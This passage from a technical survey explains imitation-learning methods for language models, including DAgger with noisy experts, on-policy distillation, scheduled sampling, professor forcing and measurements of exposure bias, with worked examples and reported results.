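If each step has its own policy and there are penalties at every step, the quadratic term returns, and the limit matches the one from 2020 except for the factor $\log K$. If the game had a single rule for all 100 steps, the learner would have seen each unusual screen about 100 times during practice and would almost always know the right button.

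A language model uses the same parameters for every token, so it shares one policy across steps. But it may not be able to represent the expert's policy, and the resulting misspecification error may be one reason interaction helps in practice. It cannot be the only reason. Sriraman and colleagues point out that learning on the student's own states also works better when the student and teacher have the same architecture and differ only in the teacher's additional reinforcement learning.

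The answer also depends on how expert help is counted. These results count whole runs, but Li and Zhang's *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each state the expert labels, and proves that an interactive learner can then beat cloning.

### An expert that makes mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues explain the advantage of interaction differently. They suppose that an ideal expert exists but that the learner has access only to a noisy version of it,

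$$\pi^*_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu,$$

which takes the ideal expert's action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$. The learner has to do as well as the ideal expert $\pi^*$. This is a reasonable description of a language model that usually gives the right next step of a proof and occasionally samples a wrong one.

The noisy expert carries out its own slips while recording a demonstration, so everything after the first slip may come from a part of the task that the ideal expert would never enter. If the expert slips at 20% of steps, only about one demonstration in 1,000 gets through 31 steps without a slip, so the learner has very little evidence about what to do near the end of a good run. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow as fast as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, exponential in the task length $T$,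 even if the learner knows the exact slip rate $\eta$ and what the expert does when it slips.

When the learner acts and the expert only labels, an expert's slip spoils a single label, because the learner does not carry it out and the next state is unaffected. A learner that has completed 30 steps correctly gets a label for step 31 that is right four times out of five, so over many runs the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. For a deterministic ideal expert, this works even if the learner doesn't know the noise, as long as no single wrong action is as likely as the right one. The number of runs needed then does not depend on $T$. In the general case, with known noise, the number of runs the method needs grows at most with $T^2$.

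They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the model writing out the intermediate sums. With a faultless expert, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest. They then made an expert that got 20% of tokens wrong and, after its first error, wrote only random ones. Cloning learned nothing from this expert, even after more than a million interactions, while their own method reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing, although it too trains on the student's own text. The main difference was that the student always took its most probable token in their method but sampled in the standard one, where a single wrong token was enough to put it where the expert's labels were random.

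The second test used grade-school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. All the interactive methods beat cloning even with the normal teacher, which solved about 60% of the problems. When the researchers raised the randomness of the teacher's sampling until the teacher solved no problems, the student learned only with one version of their method. The student was much smaller than the teacher and may have been unable to copy it exactly, so the result with the normal teacher does not isolate the effect of noise.

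The noise model assumes that the expert makes mistakes equally often in every state, including states that only a bad student would reach. This matters for language models because actual teacher models get worse in such states.

### On-policy distillation and unfamiliar prefixes

On-policy distillation is the form in which developers of language models have mostly adopted this idea. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, cite public reports on the models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as signs of a shift towards it or close variants. The student writes an answer $y$ by itself. At every token, a teacher model reads the same text so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training reduces

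$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if student and teacher agree, and large if the student gives high probability to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, whereas DAgger's expert names one action. The teacher need not be a larger model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes versions in which the teacher is the student itself with additional information, such as the solution to the problem.

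The teacher has to judge text that it would not have written, and it can be bad at this. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a teacher, Qwen3-4B, on competition mathematics problems. The teacher solved 61% of the problems from scratch, but only 29% when it had to continue from the first half of a weaker student's attempt, and 22% when it had to continue from the first 90%. A second teacher's score fell less, from 47% from scratch to 37% when continuing from the first half.

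Unfamiliar text may not explain all of this drop. The student solved only about 12% of the problems by itself, so most of the prefixes came from attempts that were going to fail, and the experiment has no comparison with half-finished attempts by the teacher. But the researchers then trained the teacher by reinforcement learning to continue from student prefixes, masking the prefixes as in the disk-cleaning example. Its success rate from the halfway point rose to 50%, so at least 21 of the 32 lost points were avoidable. Its success rate from scratch fell by almost 7 points, so it had not simply become better at mathematics. Even so, its student reached 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for a student of the original teacher.

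Other work describes how the teacher's guidance goes wrong after the student makes a mistake. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that teachers get markedly worse as the prefix grows if the student's attempt is incorrect. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities after a wrong step as a mixture of two parts, one that continues from the error and one that turns back. Fu and colleagues give an example in which the student got stuck repeating itself. The teacher agreed with each repeated token, presumably because repetition was by then the most likely continuation, so the training signal did little to discourage the loop.

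The student can therefore come to agree more with its teacher while getting worse at the task. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), an already capable student trained only on problems it was failing, and both its divergence from the teacher and its accuracy on new problems fell.

In DAgger's theory, the recoverability constant $u$ is large when the teacher can't recover from the student's mistakes. This can happen even with a mistake that is easy to repair in principle, such as a wrong line in a proof. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists several remedies that researchers have tried: cutting the student's attempt short, having the teacher rewrite it, and letting student and teacher take turns writing tokens.

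### Taking turns in a coding agent

Li and colleagues applied DAgger with a whole turn as the unit of action, so the student took some turns and the teacher took others. The students, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to repair software bugs over many turns of searching files, editing code and running commands.

The teacher takes most of the turns early in training because a weak student working alone, as in on-policy distillation, often ruins a task within a few turns. The teacher would then be labeling transcripts of attempts that had already failed.

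Li and colleagues tested the students on the 466 problems they could run from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that uses software tests to check whether a repair works.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised training on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
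| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes, teacher labels every turn | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The 4B student solved about 18 more tasks when trained with turn-by-turn mixing than with on-policy distillation, and about 20 more than with supervised training. Luck could account for part of a gap this small, but the 8B student showed a similar one. On 100 tasks held out from the training collection, the 4B student trained with mixing solved one more than the one trained with on-policy distillation. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because that method's student trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on 2,338.

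Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence by running the 4B student alone on 100 tasks at different points in its training and measuring its KL divergence from the teacher on the transcripts it produced. Under supervised training, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then climbed back to about 0.126. With turn-by-turn mixing, it also fell to about 0.10 but stayed there. Further training on the teacher's runs made the student less like the teacher in the situations it reached on its own, as one would expect if demonstrations leave those situations out. But KL divergence measures agreement with the teacher, which can increase without any gain in ability, so the success rates are needed to show that the closer agreement was useful here.

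### Handing over to the expert once

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the student begins a bug repair and a stronger model, the expert, takes over once, at a turn chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 30. The program converts the transcript into the expert's usual format without indicating that a different model wrote the beginning. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a repair and tested it.

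The expert always finishes the run, so the software's tests can check the result, and Lauffer and colleagues keep only runs that pass. In ordinary DAgger, no test can show whether a label that was never executed would have led to a working repair. In return, the method gives up DAgger's no-regret guarantee. The student's part of each transcript also goes out of date as training changes the student, unless the trainer collects new runs.

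The larger student, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on 2,000 demonstrations by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it on another 2,000 full demonstrations raised this to about 34.4%. Training it instead on 961 demonstrations and 961 runs with a handover, slightly less data in total, raised it to 39.0%. Mixtures did better than either kind of data alone, and the best model reached 40.0% after training on 961 runs with a handover and 2,000 demonstrations.

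These results depended on loss masking. Lauffer and colleagues mask the student's turns and train only on the expert's. Without the mask, the 32B student scored 31.8%, hardly better than before training, even though every run had ended in a working repair. For a 7B student, the mask made no difference.

Successful runs can still contain bad habits. Some students read the same file in pieces for dozens of turns and still solved the task, because it was easy. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or issued 20 file-reading commands in a row. These were under 4% of the runs for the 32B student, yet including them lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. The 7B student, tested on a different selection of bugs, fell from 17% to 11%, which was below its score before training.

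Training the students on runs that they had completed successfully by themselves improved the 7B student little or not at all and made the 32B student much worse. These runs consist entirely of the student's own states but contain no expert actions.

The timing of the handover made little difference when Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32B student on equal numbers of runs with early, middle and late handovers. The student started at 31.2% and scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% respectively, and the difference between early and late is 8 bugs out of 500. Later handovers should teach more if the student's transcripts drift further from the expert's as a run goes on. Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift on ten tasks by converting transcripts into vectors and comparing their distributions. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after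 that.

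## What did scheduled sampling and professor forcing do, and where did they go wrong?

DAgger and on-policy distillation need an expert that can answer in any state the learner reaches. Most text datasets don't include one. A translation dataset, for example, contains a human translator's sentence but doesn't show how to continue after a model's mistake. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which lets a model practise continuing from its own words without such an expert. It still uses the original text as the target, which causes most of the method's problems.

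### A coin flip at every token

Suppose a model trains on "I took a long walk" again, this time with scheduled sampling:

1. The model predicts the first word, and the update makes the true word, "I", more probable.
2. The trainer flips a coin that comes up heads with probability $\epsilon_i$. On heads, the model's next input is the true word "I". On tails, it is the model's own prediction, perhaps "We".
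3. The model predicts the second word from that input. The update makes "took" more probable, whichever word the model has just read.
4. The trainer flips the coin again for the second word, and so on to the end of the sentence.

The model's own prediction can be its most probable word or a word sampled from its probabilities. The update changes how the model continues from "We", but doesn't account for how choosing "We" affected later words.

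With $\epsilon_i = 1$ this is teacher forcing, and with $\epsilon_i = 0$ the model always continues from its own output, as it does in use. An untrained model's own words are close to random, so Bengio and colleagues start with a high $\epsilon_i$ and lower it as training goes on. If $i$ is the number of the training batch, their three schedules are

$$\text{linear: } \epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon, k - ci) \qquad \text{exponential: } \epsilon_i = k^i \qquad \text{inverse sigmoid: } \epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + \exp(i/k)}.$$

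The constants $k$ and $c$ set how fast the share of true tokens falls, and in the linear schedule $\epsilon$ is the minimum share. The table gives the chance of showing the true token under each schedule, using invented constants chosen so that all three reach about one half near batch 7,000.

| Batch | Linear ($k=1$, $c=1/14{,}000$, minimum 0.1) | Exponential ($k=0.9999$) | Inverse sigmoid ($k=1{,}000$) |
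|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 64% | 61% | 87% |
| 7,000 | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 29% | 37% | 4% |
| 15,000 | 10% | 22% | 0.03% |

The inverse sigmoid stays close to teacher forcing for a long time, then switches quickly to the model's own predictions. Bengio and colleagues used it for two of their tasks and the linear schedule for the third, but did not report how the schedules compare. Hal Daumé, first author on the SEARN paper, complained about this in his 2016 blog post *a dagger by any other name scheduled*. He regards scheduled sampling as DAgger applied to neural networks with new schedules, and points out that DAgger's theory does not cover a linear schedule that stops above zero.

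It is not even clear that the share of true values fed to the model should fall during training. Teutsch and Mäder trained recurrent networks to forecast chaotic systems, in which small errors grow fast. They found that lowering this share could end training too early, and that raising it over time gave better forecasts.

### Captions, parse trees and speech

For image captioning, Bengio and colleagues trained on 75,000 photographs with five human captions each. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6 and the score on CIDEr, another measure of overlap, from 89.5 to 92.1. The score on a third measure, METEOR, barely changed. The system that won the 2015 captioning challenge on this collection of images used scheduled sampling.

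Some of the gain came simply from adding noise. Replacing the model's predictions with random words from the dictionary still raised BLEU to 29.2 and CIDEr to 90.9, which is about a fifth of the full gain on BLEU and half on CIDEr. A model that trained only on its own words scored 11.2 on BLEU. Flipping the coin once per caption, so that the words were either all true or all the model's own, worked just as badly.

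The second task was parsing, in which the model writes out a sentence's grammatical tree as a series of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised agreement with the correct trees from 86.5 to 88.1 out of 100. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch between training and use or only kept the model from memorizing its 40,000 training sentences. Training only on the model's own symbols failed again and produced many invalid trees.

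The same treatment worked well in speech recognition. The model had to assign one of 180 sound labels to each short slice of a recording, and recordings averaged about 300 slices.

| Chance of showing the true previous label | Error when given true previous labels | Error when running on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout (teacher forcing) | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| From 90% down to 50% | 19.8% | 42.0% |
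| From 50% down to 0% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| From 25% down to 0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| 0% throughout | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The two error columns come from different sets of recordings, so small differences between them mean little, but the pattern is clear. Neighbouring slices usually have the same label. Bengio and colleagues think the teacher-forced model therefore relied too much on the previous label and too little on the sound, like the car that keeps braking because it braked a moment ago. The model trained only on its own labels learned to ignore them and use the sound.

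Ignoring earlier output does little harm in this task, because the correct label for slice 40 depends on the sound in slice 40, whatever label the model gave slice 39. In a caption, by contrast, the right fourth word depends on the first three.

### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that the model learns the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data and enough flexibility to represent the right ones. A made-up collection of two-word texts shows why.

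Half the texts are "yes yes" and the other half are "no no". A correct model chooses its first word at random and then repeats it, and teacher forcing teaches exactly this. Now suppose the trainer uses scheduled sampling and shows the true first word with probability $p$. The model reads "yes" and has to predict the second word. There are two ways it can have got there:

- With probability $p$, the trainer showed the true first word. The text is then "yes yes", and the target is "yes".
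- With probability $1-p$, the model produced "yes" itself. It did so without reference to the text, which is equally likely to be "yes yes" or "no no". The target is therefore "yes" half the time and "no" half the time.

The model learns to repeat the first word with probability

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is 1, which is correct. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0.75. At $p = 0$ it is 0.5, so the second word no longer depends on the first. Half of the model's outputs are then "yes no" or "no yes", neither of which occurs in the data.

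Huszár's analysis covers any pair of tokens $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the model's, and suppose the model already has the right probabilities for the first token. Then the best it can do under scheduled sampling is

$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1 = z) = p\,P(x_2 \mid x_1 = z) + (1-p)\,P(x_2).$$

The last term, $P(x_2)$, is how often a token occurs in second position, regardless of the first token. As $p$ falls, the model moves towards predicting only how common each token is at each position. Huszár writes that a recurrent network would then use its memory "merely to implement a simple counter". The schedules lower $p$ during training, so the distortion is worst at the end.

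In a longer example from Daumé's post, the original sentence is "The little bird flew into the mailbox", and the model has skipped "little" and written "The bird". A sensible continuation is "flew", but the third word of the original is "bird", so scheduled sampling trains the model to write "The bird bird flew into the mailbox".

Huszár guessed that scheduled sampling won a captioning challenge because training stopped before the model reached the wrong optimum, and because a lucky combination of settings helped. Another possible reason follows from his formula. A captioning model also has the photograph as input, so every probability in the formula should be conditional on it. If the input fully determines the output, the earlier tokens add no information, both terms on the right are equal, and the distortion disappears. The harm therefore depends on how much information the earlier tokens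 add to the input, which may be why scheduled sampling did so well on speech.

The parser that trained only on its own symbols failed, although by this argument such training should be nearly harmless in parsing too, since most sentences have only one correct tree. It probably failed because a parser has to track its position in the sequence. If it leaves out one symbol, every later target is off by one position, whereas the labels in the speech task stay lined up with the recording.

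Changing which wrong words the model reads does not remove the problem. O'Neill and Bollegala (2021), in *k-Neighbor Based Curriculum Sampling for Sequence Prediction*, sometimes replace the true word with one of similar meaning instead of the model's prediction. They argue that their objective keeps a unique optimum because the replacements don't depend on the model, but that optimum can still be wrong. Suppose the second word should always repeat the first, which is either "yes" or "no". If the trainer swapped the first word for the other in 10% of cases, the model would learn to repeat the word it reads only 90% of the time. Close synonyms would do less damage, because much the same words can follow them as follow the original.

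### A label for the state reached

The fault arises in step 3 of the procedure, where the target still belongs to the original sentence even if the model has just read something else. Suppose an expert supplies the target instead. After "yes", the expert answers "yes", no matter who wrote the first word. The model then learns to repeat with probability

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 1 = 1$$

for every value of $p$, including 0. In the general formula, the expert's label turns the second $P(x_2)$ into $P(x_2 \mid x_1 = z)$, and the mixture equals the truth. DAgger labels states in this way, so it can hand over to the learner completely without distorting what the learner is supposed to learn. In the handwriting test of Ross and colleagues, the original text could serve as the expert, because the letter in an image is the same whatever the model guessed for the letter before.

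Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, found a way to compute the expert's answer for speech recognition. Their model writes a transcript one character at a time, so a missing letter shifts everything after it. They measure errors by edit distance, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the transcript. For any unfinished transcript, an efficient algorithm finds every next character that still allows the lowest possible edit distance. If the correct text begins "as he talks" and the model has written "as e", those characters are "h", "e" and a space. Each can still lead to a transcript with only one error, and the training target gives them equal probability.

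They compared training methods on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud:

| Text the model reads in training | Target | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript (teacher forcing) | Next character of the original | 10.6% |
| Mixture, well-tuned schedule | Next character of the original | 10.2% |
| Only the model's own output | Next character of the original | 35.6% |
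| Only the model's own output | All best next characters for what it has written | 9.3% |

The last two models both read only their own output in training, so the difference between 35.6% and 9.3% comes from the targets. Sabour and colleagues also took a model that had finished scheduled sampling and trained it further on its own output alone, still with the original targets. Its character error rate rose only from 3.6% to 3.8%. The wrong targets seem to have done harm mostly by preventing an untrained model from learning the task, and much less by making a trained model worse.

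A computed expert is also only as good as the measure it uses. If the model has written "The bird" and the original is "The little bird flew into the mailbox", edit distance in words allows three continuations: "flew", "bird" and "little". Each can lead to a sentence one edit away from the original, so "The bird bird flew" counts as no worse than "The bird flew". In a comment on *a dagger by any other name scheduled*, a member of Ranzato's team reported trying an expert that maximized BLEU. Its continuations were often ungrammatical, and it suggested "the" whenever the model had left one out. Edit distance works better for speech recognition because it is close to what people want from a transcript. Open-ended text has no such formula, and on-policy distillation uses a teacher model instead.

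### A translation model that expects mistakes

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested Huszár's prediction that scheduled sampling teaches models to ignore the words they have already generated. They measured the relative contributions of the source sentence and the translation so far to each predicted word. As a translation grew longer, teacher-forced models relied less on the source and more on the translation so far. Models trained with scheduled sampling made this shift more slowly, as Huszár's argument implies.

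Korakakis and Vlachos think this is good for translation, because the source sentence is always right and the model's own words may not be. But it has a price. They let the models predict each word from the correct earlier words, which ought to make the task easier. These are the BLEU scores of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, translating from German to English:

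| Training | Running on its own words | Given the correct earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.7 | 29.8 |
| Scheduled sampling with a penalty for forgetting | 35.2 | 33.2 |

Scheduled sampling improved scores by about half a point in normal use but lowered them by nearly five when the model was given the correct history. The loss was between 3.8 and 5.2 points across both network types and both language pairs tested. The speech models of 2015 had shown the same pattern. When given true labels, the models that finished training entirely on their own labels had more than twice the error rate of the teacher-forced model.

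Korakakis and Vlachos attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill as it learns a new one. To counter this, they penalize changes to the parameters that matter most for predicting from correct text. The penalty recovers more than half of the loss and also improves normal translation, which supports their explanation. However, Huszár's formula predicts a loss even without forgetting, because the training targets lead the model to give less weight to a correct history. The penalty would help in either case because it keeps the model close to its teacher-forced starting point.

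### Professor forcing

*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) avoided the problem of wrong targets by giving self-generated text no targets. It used recurrent networks, which summarize the sequence so far in a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and carry it from one step to the next. If the hidden states are similar whether the network reads correct text or its own, what it has learned from correct text should also work when it generates text freely.

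A second network, the discriminator, judges whether they look alike. It receives a record $B(y)$ of the hidden states, and in some versions also the output probabilities, from a whole sequence $y$. It then estimates the probability $D$ that the record comes from teacher forcing, which is true of half its examples. Leaving out any additional input such as the text to be written by hand, its loss is

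$$C_d = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[-\log D(B(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[-\log(1 - D(B(y)))\big],$$

where $y \sim P_\theta$ means that the first network, the generator, wrote the sequence itself. The generator in turn reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[-\log D(B(y))\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary teacher-forcing loss. The second is large when the discriminator correctly classifies a free-running record, so reducing it makes the free-running states more like the teacher-forced ones. An optional third term also moves the teacher-forced states towards the free-running ones.

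The generator and discriminator have to stay evenly matched. A poor discriminator gives the generator a bad training signal, so Lamb and colleagues use that signal only while the discriminator classifies more than 75% of records correctly. When its accuracy exceeds 99%, they stop training it until the generator catches up.

Professor forcing handles the yes/no texts correctly. A correct model running freely writes "yes yes" and "no no" equally often, just like the data, so its hidden states have the same distribution in both modes and the discriminator can do no better than chance. But unlike an expert, the discriminator cannot supply the right continuation after a mistake. It can only push the network towards states that resemble those of correct text.

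Lamb and colleagues compared the method with teacher forcing on several kinds of sequence:

| Task | Teacher forcing | Professor forcing |
|---|---|---|
| News text, one character at a time (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| News text, one word at a time | No difference | No difference |
| Handwriting (share of 768 paired comparisons won) | 23% | 77% |
| Sung chant (average rating from 1 to 3) | 1.30 | 2.20 |

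In the handwriting task, both models trained on stretches of 50 pen movements, enough for a few letters, and then had to generate 1,000. The professor-forced model had already generated sequences of 1,000 movements in training, and the discriminator compared them with real handwriting 50 movements at a time. Scheduled sampling could not have trained on sequences that long, because it requires a true target at every step and the training examples end after 50. For the chant, the networks produced four seconds of sound as 4,000 values, and 29 listeners rated five samples from each method without knowing which method had produced them. Professor forcing reduced the average distance between teacher-forced and free-running hidden states from 22.8 to 16.4.

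Professor forcing helped mainly on long sequences. In speech synthesis, Lamb and colleagues found no difference when they trained on fewer than 100 steps. They also found none on word-level text, and suspect this is because long-range connections matter less there than in character-level text. Training on characters took three times as long as with teacher forcing, because the generator also had to produce its own sequences and the discriminator had to process both these and the teacher-forced ones. Teutsch and Mäder mention a 2019 speech synthesis system that combined professor forcing with scheduled sampling and produced more intelligible speech.

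### When teacher forcing became parallel

Scheduled sampling added almost no extra time for Bengio and colleagues because a recurrent network already has to process a sentence one token at a time. A transformer can predict every position in a text at once, provided that it has all the earlier tokens in advance. Teacher forcing makes this possible because the whole text is known. Scheduled sampling prevents it because the model has to produce its second token before it can compute the third. Professor forcing has the same drawback, and Lamb and colleagues themselves warned that it would be very slow with a network that relied on parallel training.

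*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) compared the training speeds of teacher forcing and scheduled sampling on a small transformer that wrote dialogue replies. Teacher forcing ran at 47 steps per second and scheduled sampling at 0.13. At these speeds, 10,000 steps take less than four minutes with teacher forcing and more than 21 hours with scheduled sampling.

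Duckworth and colleagues use two passes. In the first, the transformer reads the correct text and predicts every token at once. Some of the true tokens are then replaced with these predictions, and the model trains on the mixture in the second pass. This ran at 35 steps per second. However, each first-pass prediction is based on the correct preceding text, so the mixture may not resemble the model's own writing. In "I took a long walk", the model might predict "went" after "I" and "the" after "I took". The mixture could then begin "I went the", which the model would be unlikely to write. More passes make the mixture more realistic, and Duckworth and colleagues prove that it matches what the model generates if there are as many passes as tokens and every token is replaced. In their dialogue test, though, extra passes brought no clear improvement.

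The gains from this faster version were uneven. With one pass of replacement, the average BLEU score on dialogue rose from 14.1 to 14.6, and generated images improved considerably. Summaries from a model with 60 million parameters got slightly better, but for one with 210 million the result depended on the decoding method. Translation did not improve, scoring 28.6 against 28.7 for teacher forcing. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that translations may be too short to benefit, which would fit what Lamb and colleagues found for professor forcing. If the trainer eventually replaced every token, the dialogue score fell to 5.6, so parallel training did not fix the earlier problem with training models only on their own output.

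The two-pass method became the usual way to apply scheduled sampling to transformers, according to *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Researchers kept adjusting the schedule. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) makes the chance of replacing a token depend on its position in the sentence, and *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (2023) adds a loss based on imitation learning. On-policy distillation changes the training target instead of the schedule.

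## How much does exposure bias harm language models?

Researchers designed scheduled sampling and professor forcing to reduce exposure bias, but the gains were uneven, and teacher forcing remained the standard way to train language models. One possible reason is that exposure bias does little harm. The dispute over how much harm it does began in 2015 and often treats three questions as one: whether a model's output gets worse as it grows longer, whether the model's earlier errors are the cause, and whether training on its own output fixes the problem. The answers can differ, since a model might lose accuracy over a long text just because long inputs are hard to use, even if they contain no mistakes.

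### Early gains from self-written text

Ranzato and colleagues, who named exposure bias, supported their case with a training method called MIXER. A recurrent network first learns by teacher forcing. It then generates the last two or three words of each text itself and is rewarded according to the score of the finished text. The generated part grows until it covers the whole text. Translations and captions are scored with BLEU, and summaries with ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs from a human summary also occur in the model's.

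| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER did best on all three tasks, but it both trains the network on its own words and optimizes directly for the score used in the comparison. Another result suggests that the second change mattered a good deal. On summarization, a network rewarded for ROUGE-2 scored only 5.8 on BLEU, below the teacher-forced network's 8.2, even though it had also trained on its own words. A network rewarded for BLEU beat teacher forcing on both scores. The table therefore shows that teacher forcing left room for improvement, but not how much of the shortfall came from exposure bias.

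### Corrupted histories and self-recovery

A more direct test changes only the text the model continues from. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, ran this test on a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The model was given the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words that either came from the article or had been generated by the model, and then generated another 20. If exposure bias did serious harm, those last 20 words should have been clearly better after human text, and the advantage should have grown as the preceding text got longer.

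Neither happened. Scores for quality and diversity differed by about 1% at most. Human raters graded the continuations from 0 to 5. At the shortest length, they gave 3.74 after human text and 3.72 after the model's own text, and at the longest, they gave 3.61 and 3.59. They found the continuations about 3% less consistent with the model's own text than with human text, but the model's text was also harder to continue consistently.

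He et al. then shuffled the words in the history. BLEU was 6% lower than after intact text when the history was 20 words long, and 10% lower when it was 60 words long. The drop was smaller when the model wrote some more text between the shuffled part and the scored part, an effect they call self-recovery. In one example, the model was given a jumble of words about an air force officer and continued with a grammatical account of who replaced him in 1942.

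They also object to the idea that teacher forcing is a biased objective. Maximizing the probability of the training text is the same as minimizing

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_D \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim P_D}\left[\log \frac{P_D(W)}{P_\theta(W)}\right],$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of human texts $W$ and $P_\theta$ is the distribution of texts that the model writes when it runs freely. A perfect score therefore requires perfect free-running text. For a model to do much worse on its own histories, it would have to produce often the very openings that it continues badly. Openings that a trained model produces often are usually common in the training data too, so it has had plenty of practice with them.

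The argument is correct at the optimum but is less informative about imperfect models. Suppose a model writes gibberish in 10% of its texts and otherwise matches human writing exactly. It then gives every human text 0.9 times the probability it should, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.1 for a whole text. Spread over 100 words, that is 0.001 per word, compared with a typical loss of around 3 per word. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to stop writing gibberish, although a user would see it in one text out of ten.

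The experiment also has limits. He et al. point out that a model that ignores all earlier words would pass their tests. They also sampled words at random from the model's probabilities and tested histories no longer than about 100 words.

### Translations of unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that the harm depends on how familiar the input is. They trained a transformer to translate German medical texts into English and then tested it on medical texts and on subtitles, legal texts, computer manuals and the Koran. Human judges classed 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the others as hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the original. For example, the model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it."

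To learn how the model comes to produce such a sentence, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability it assigned to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the correct translation was more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable. Once the model had begun a sentence from the wrong subject area, the German original did little to steer it back to the correct translation. On medical texts, the first few words of the correct translation were so much more probable that the model seldom began the wrong sentence.

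They then continued training with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model writes four translations of each sentence and learns to favour those with higher BLEU scores. This reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar texts from 33% to 26% and raised BLEU there from 11.2 to 12.0, but BLEU on familiar medical texts stayed at about 59. Like MIXER, this training uses the test score as its reward, so part of the gain may be unrelated to exposure bias. The word probabilities are better evidence that the model relied too much on its own history, because they come from the original model.

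### Counting errors along the way

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues treat teacher forcing as behaviour cloning and measure where a model falls between isolated errors and the quadratic bound $T^2\varepsilon$. The model was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. It continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages, each to a maximum of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the human writer. The error at each token is how far the first model's probabilities are from the second's, and the excess error up to length $l$ is

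$$\frac{R_l - l\,\varepsilon_l}{l\,\varepsilon_l}.$$

Here $R_l$ is the total error on text the model wrote itself and $\varepsilon_l$ is its average error per token on human text. The excess is zero if errors do not accumulate. It depended strongly on how the model chose its words:

| How the model picks the next token | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% |
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% |
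| Random, according to its probabilities | 39% |
| Random, with the probabilities made more even | 25% |

Every row used the same model, so the harm from the same training mismatch can depend on how its tokens are chosen. Always taking the most probable token also led to loops, such as a sentence about a naval blockade that repeated until the text ended.

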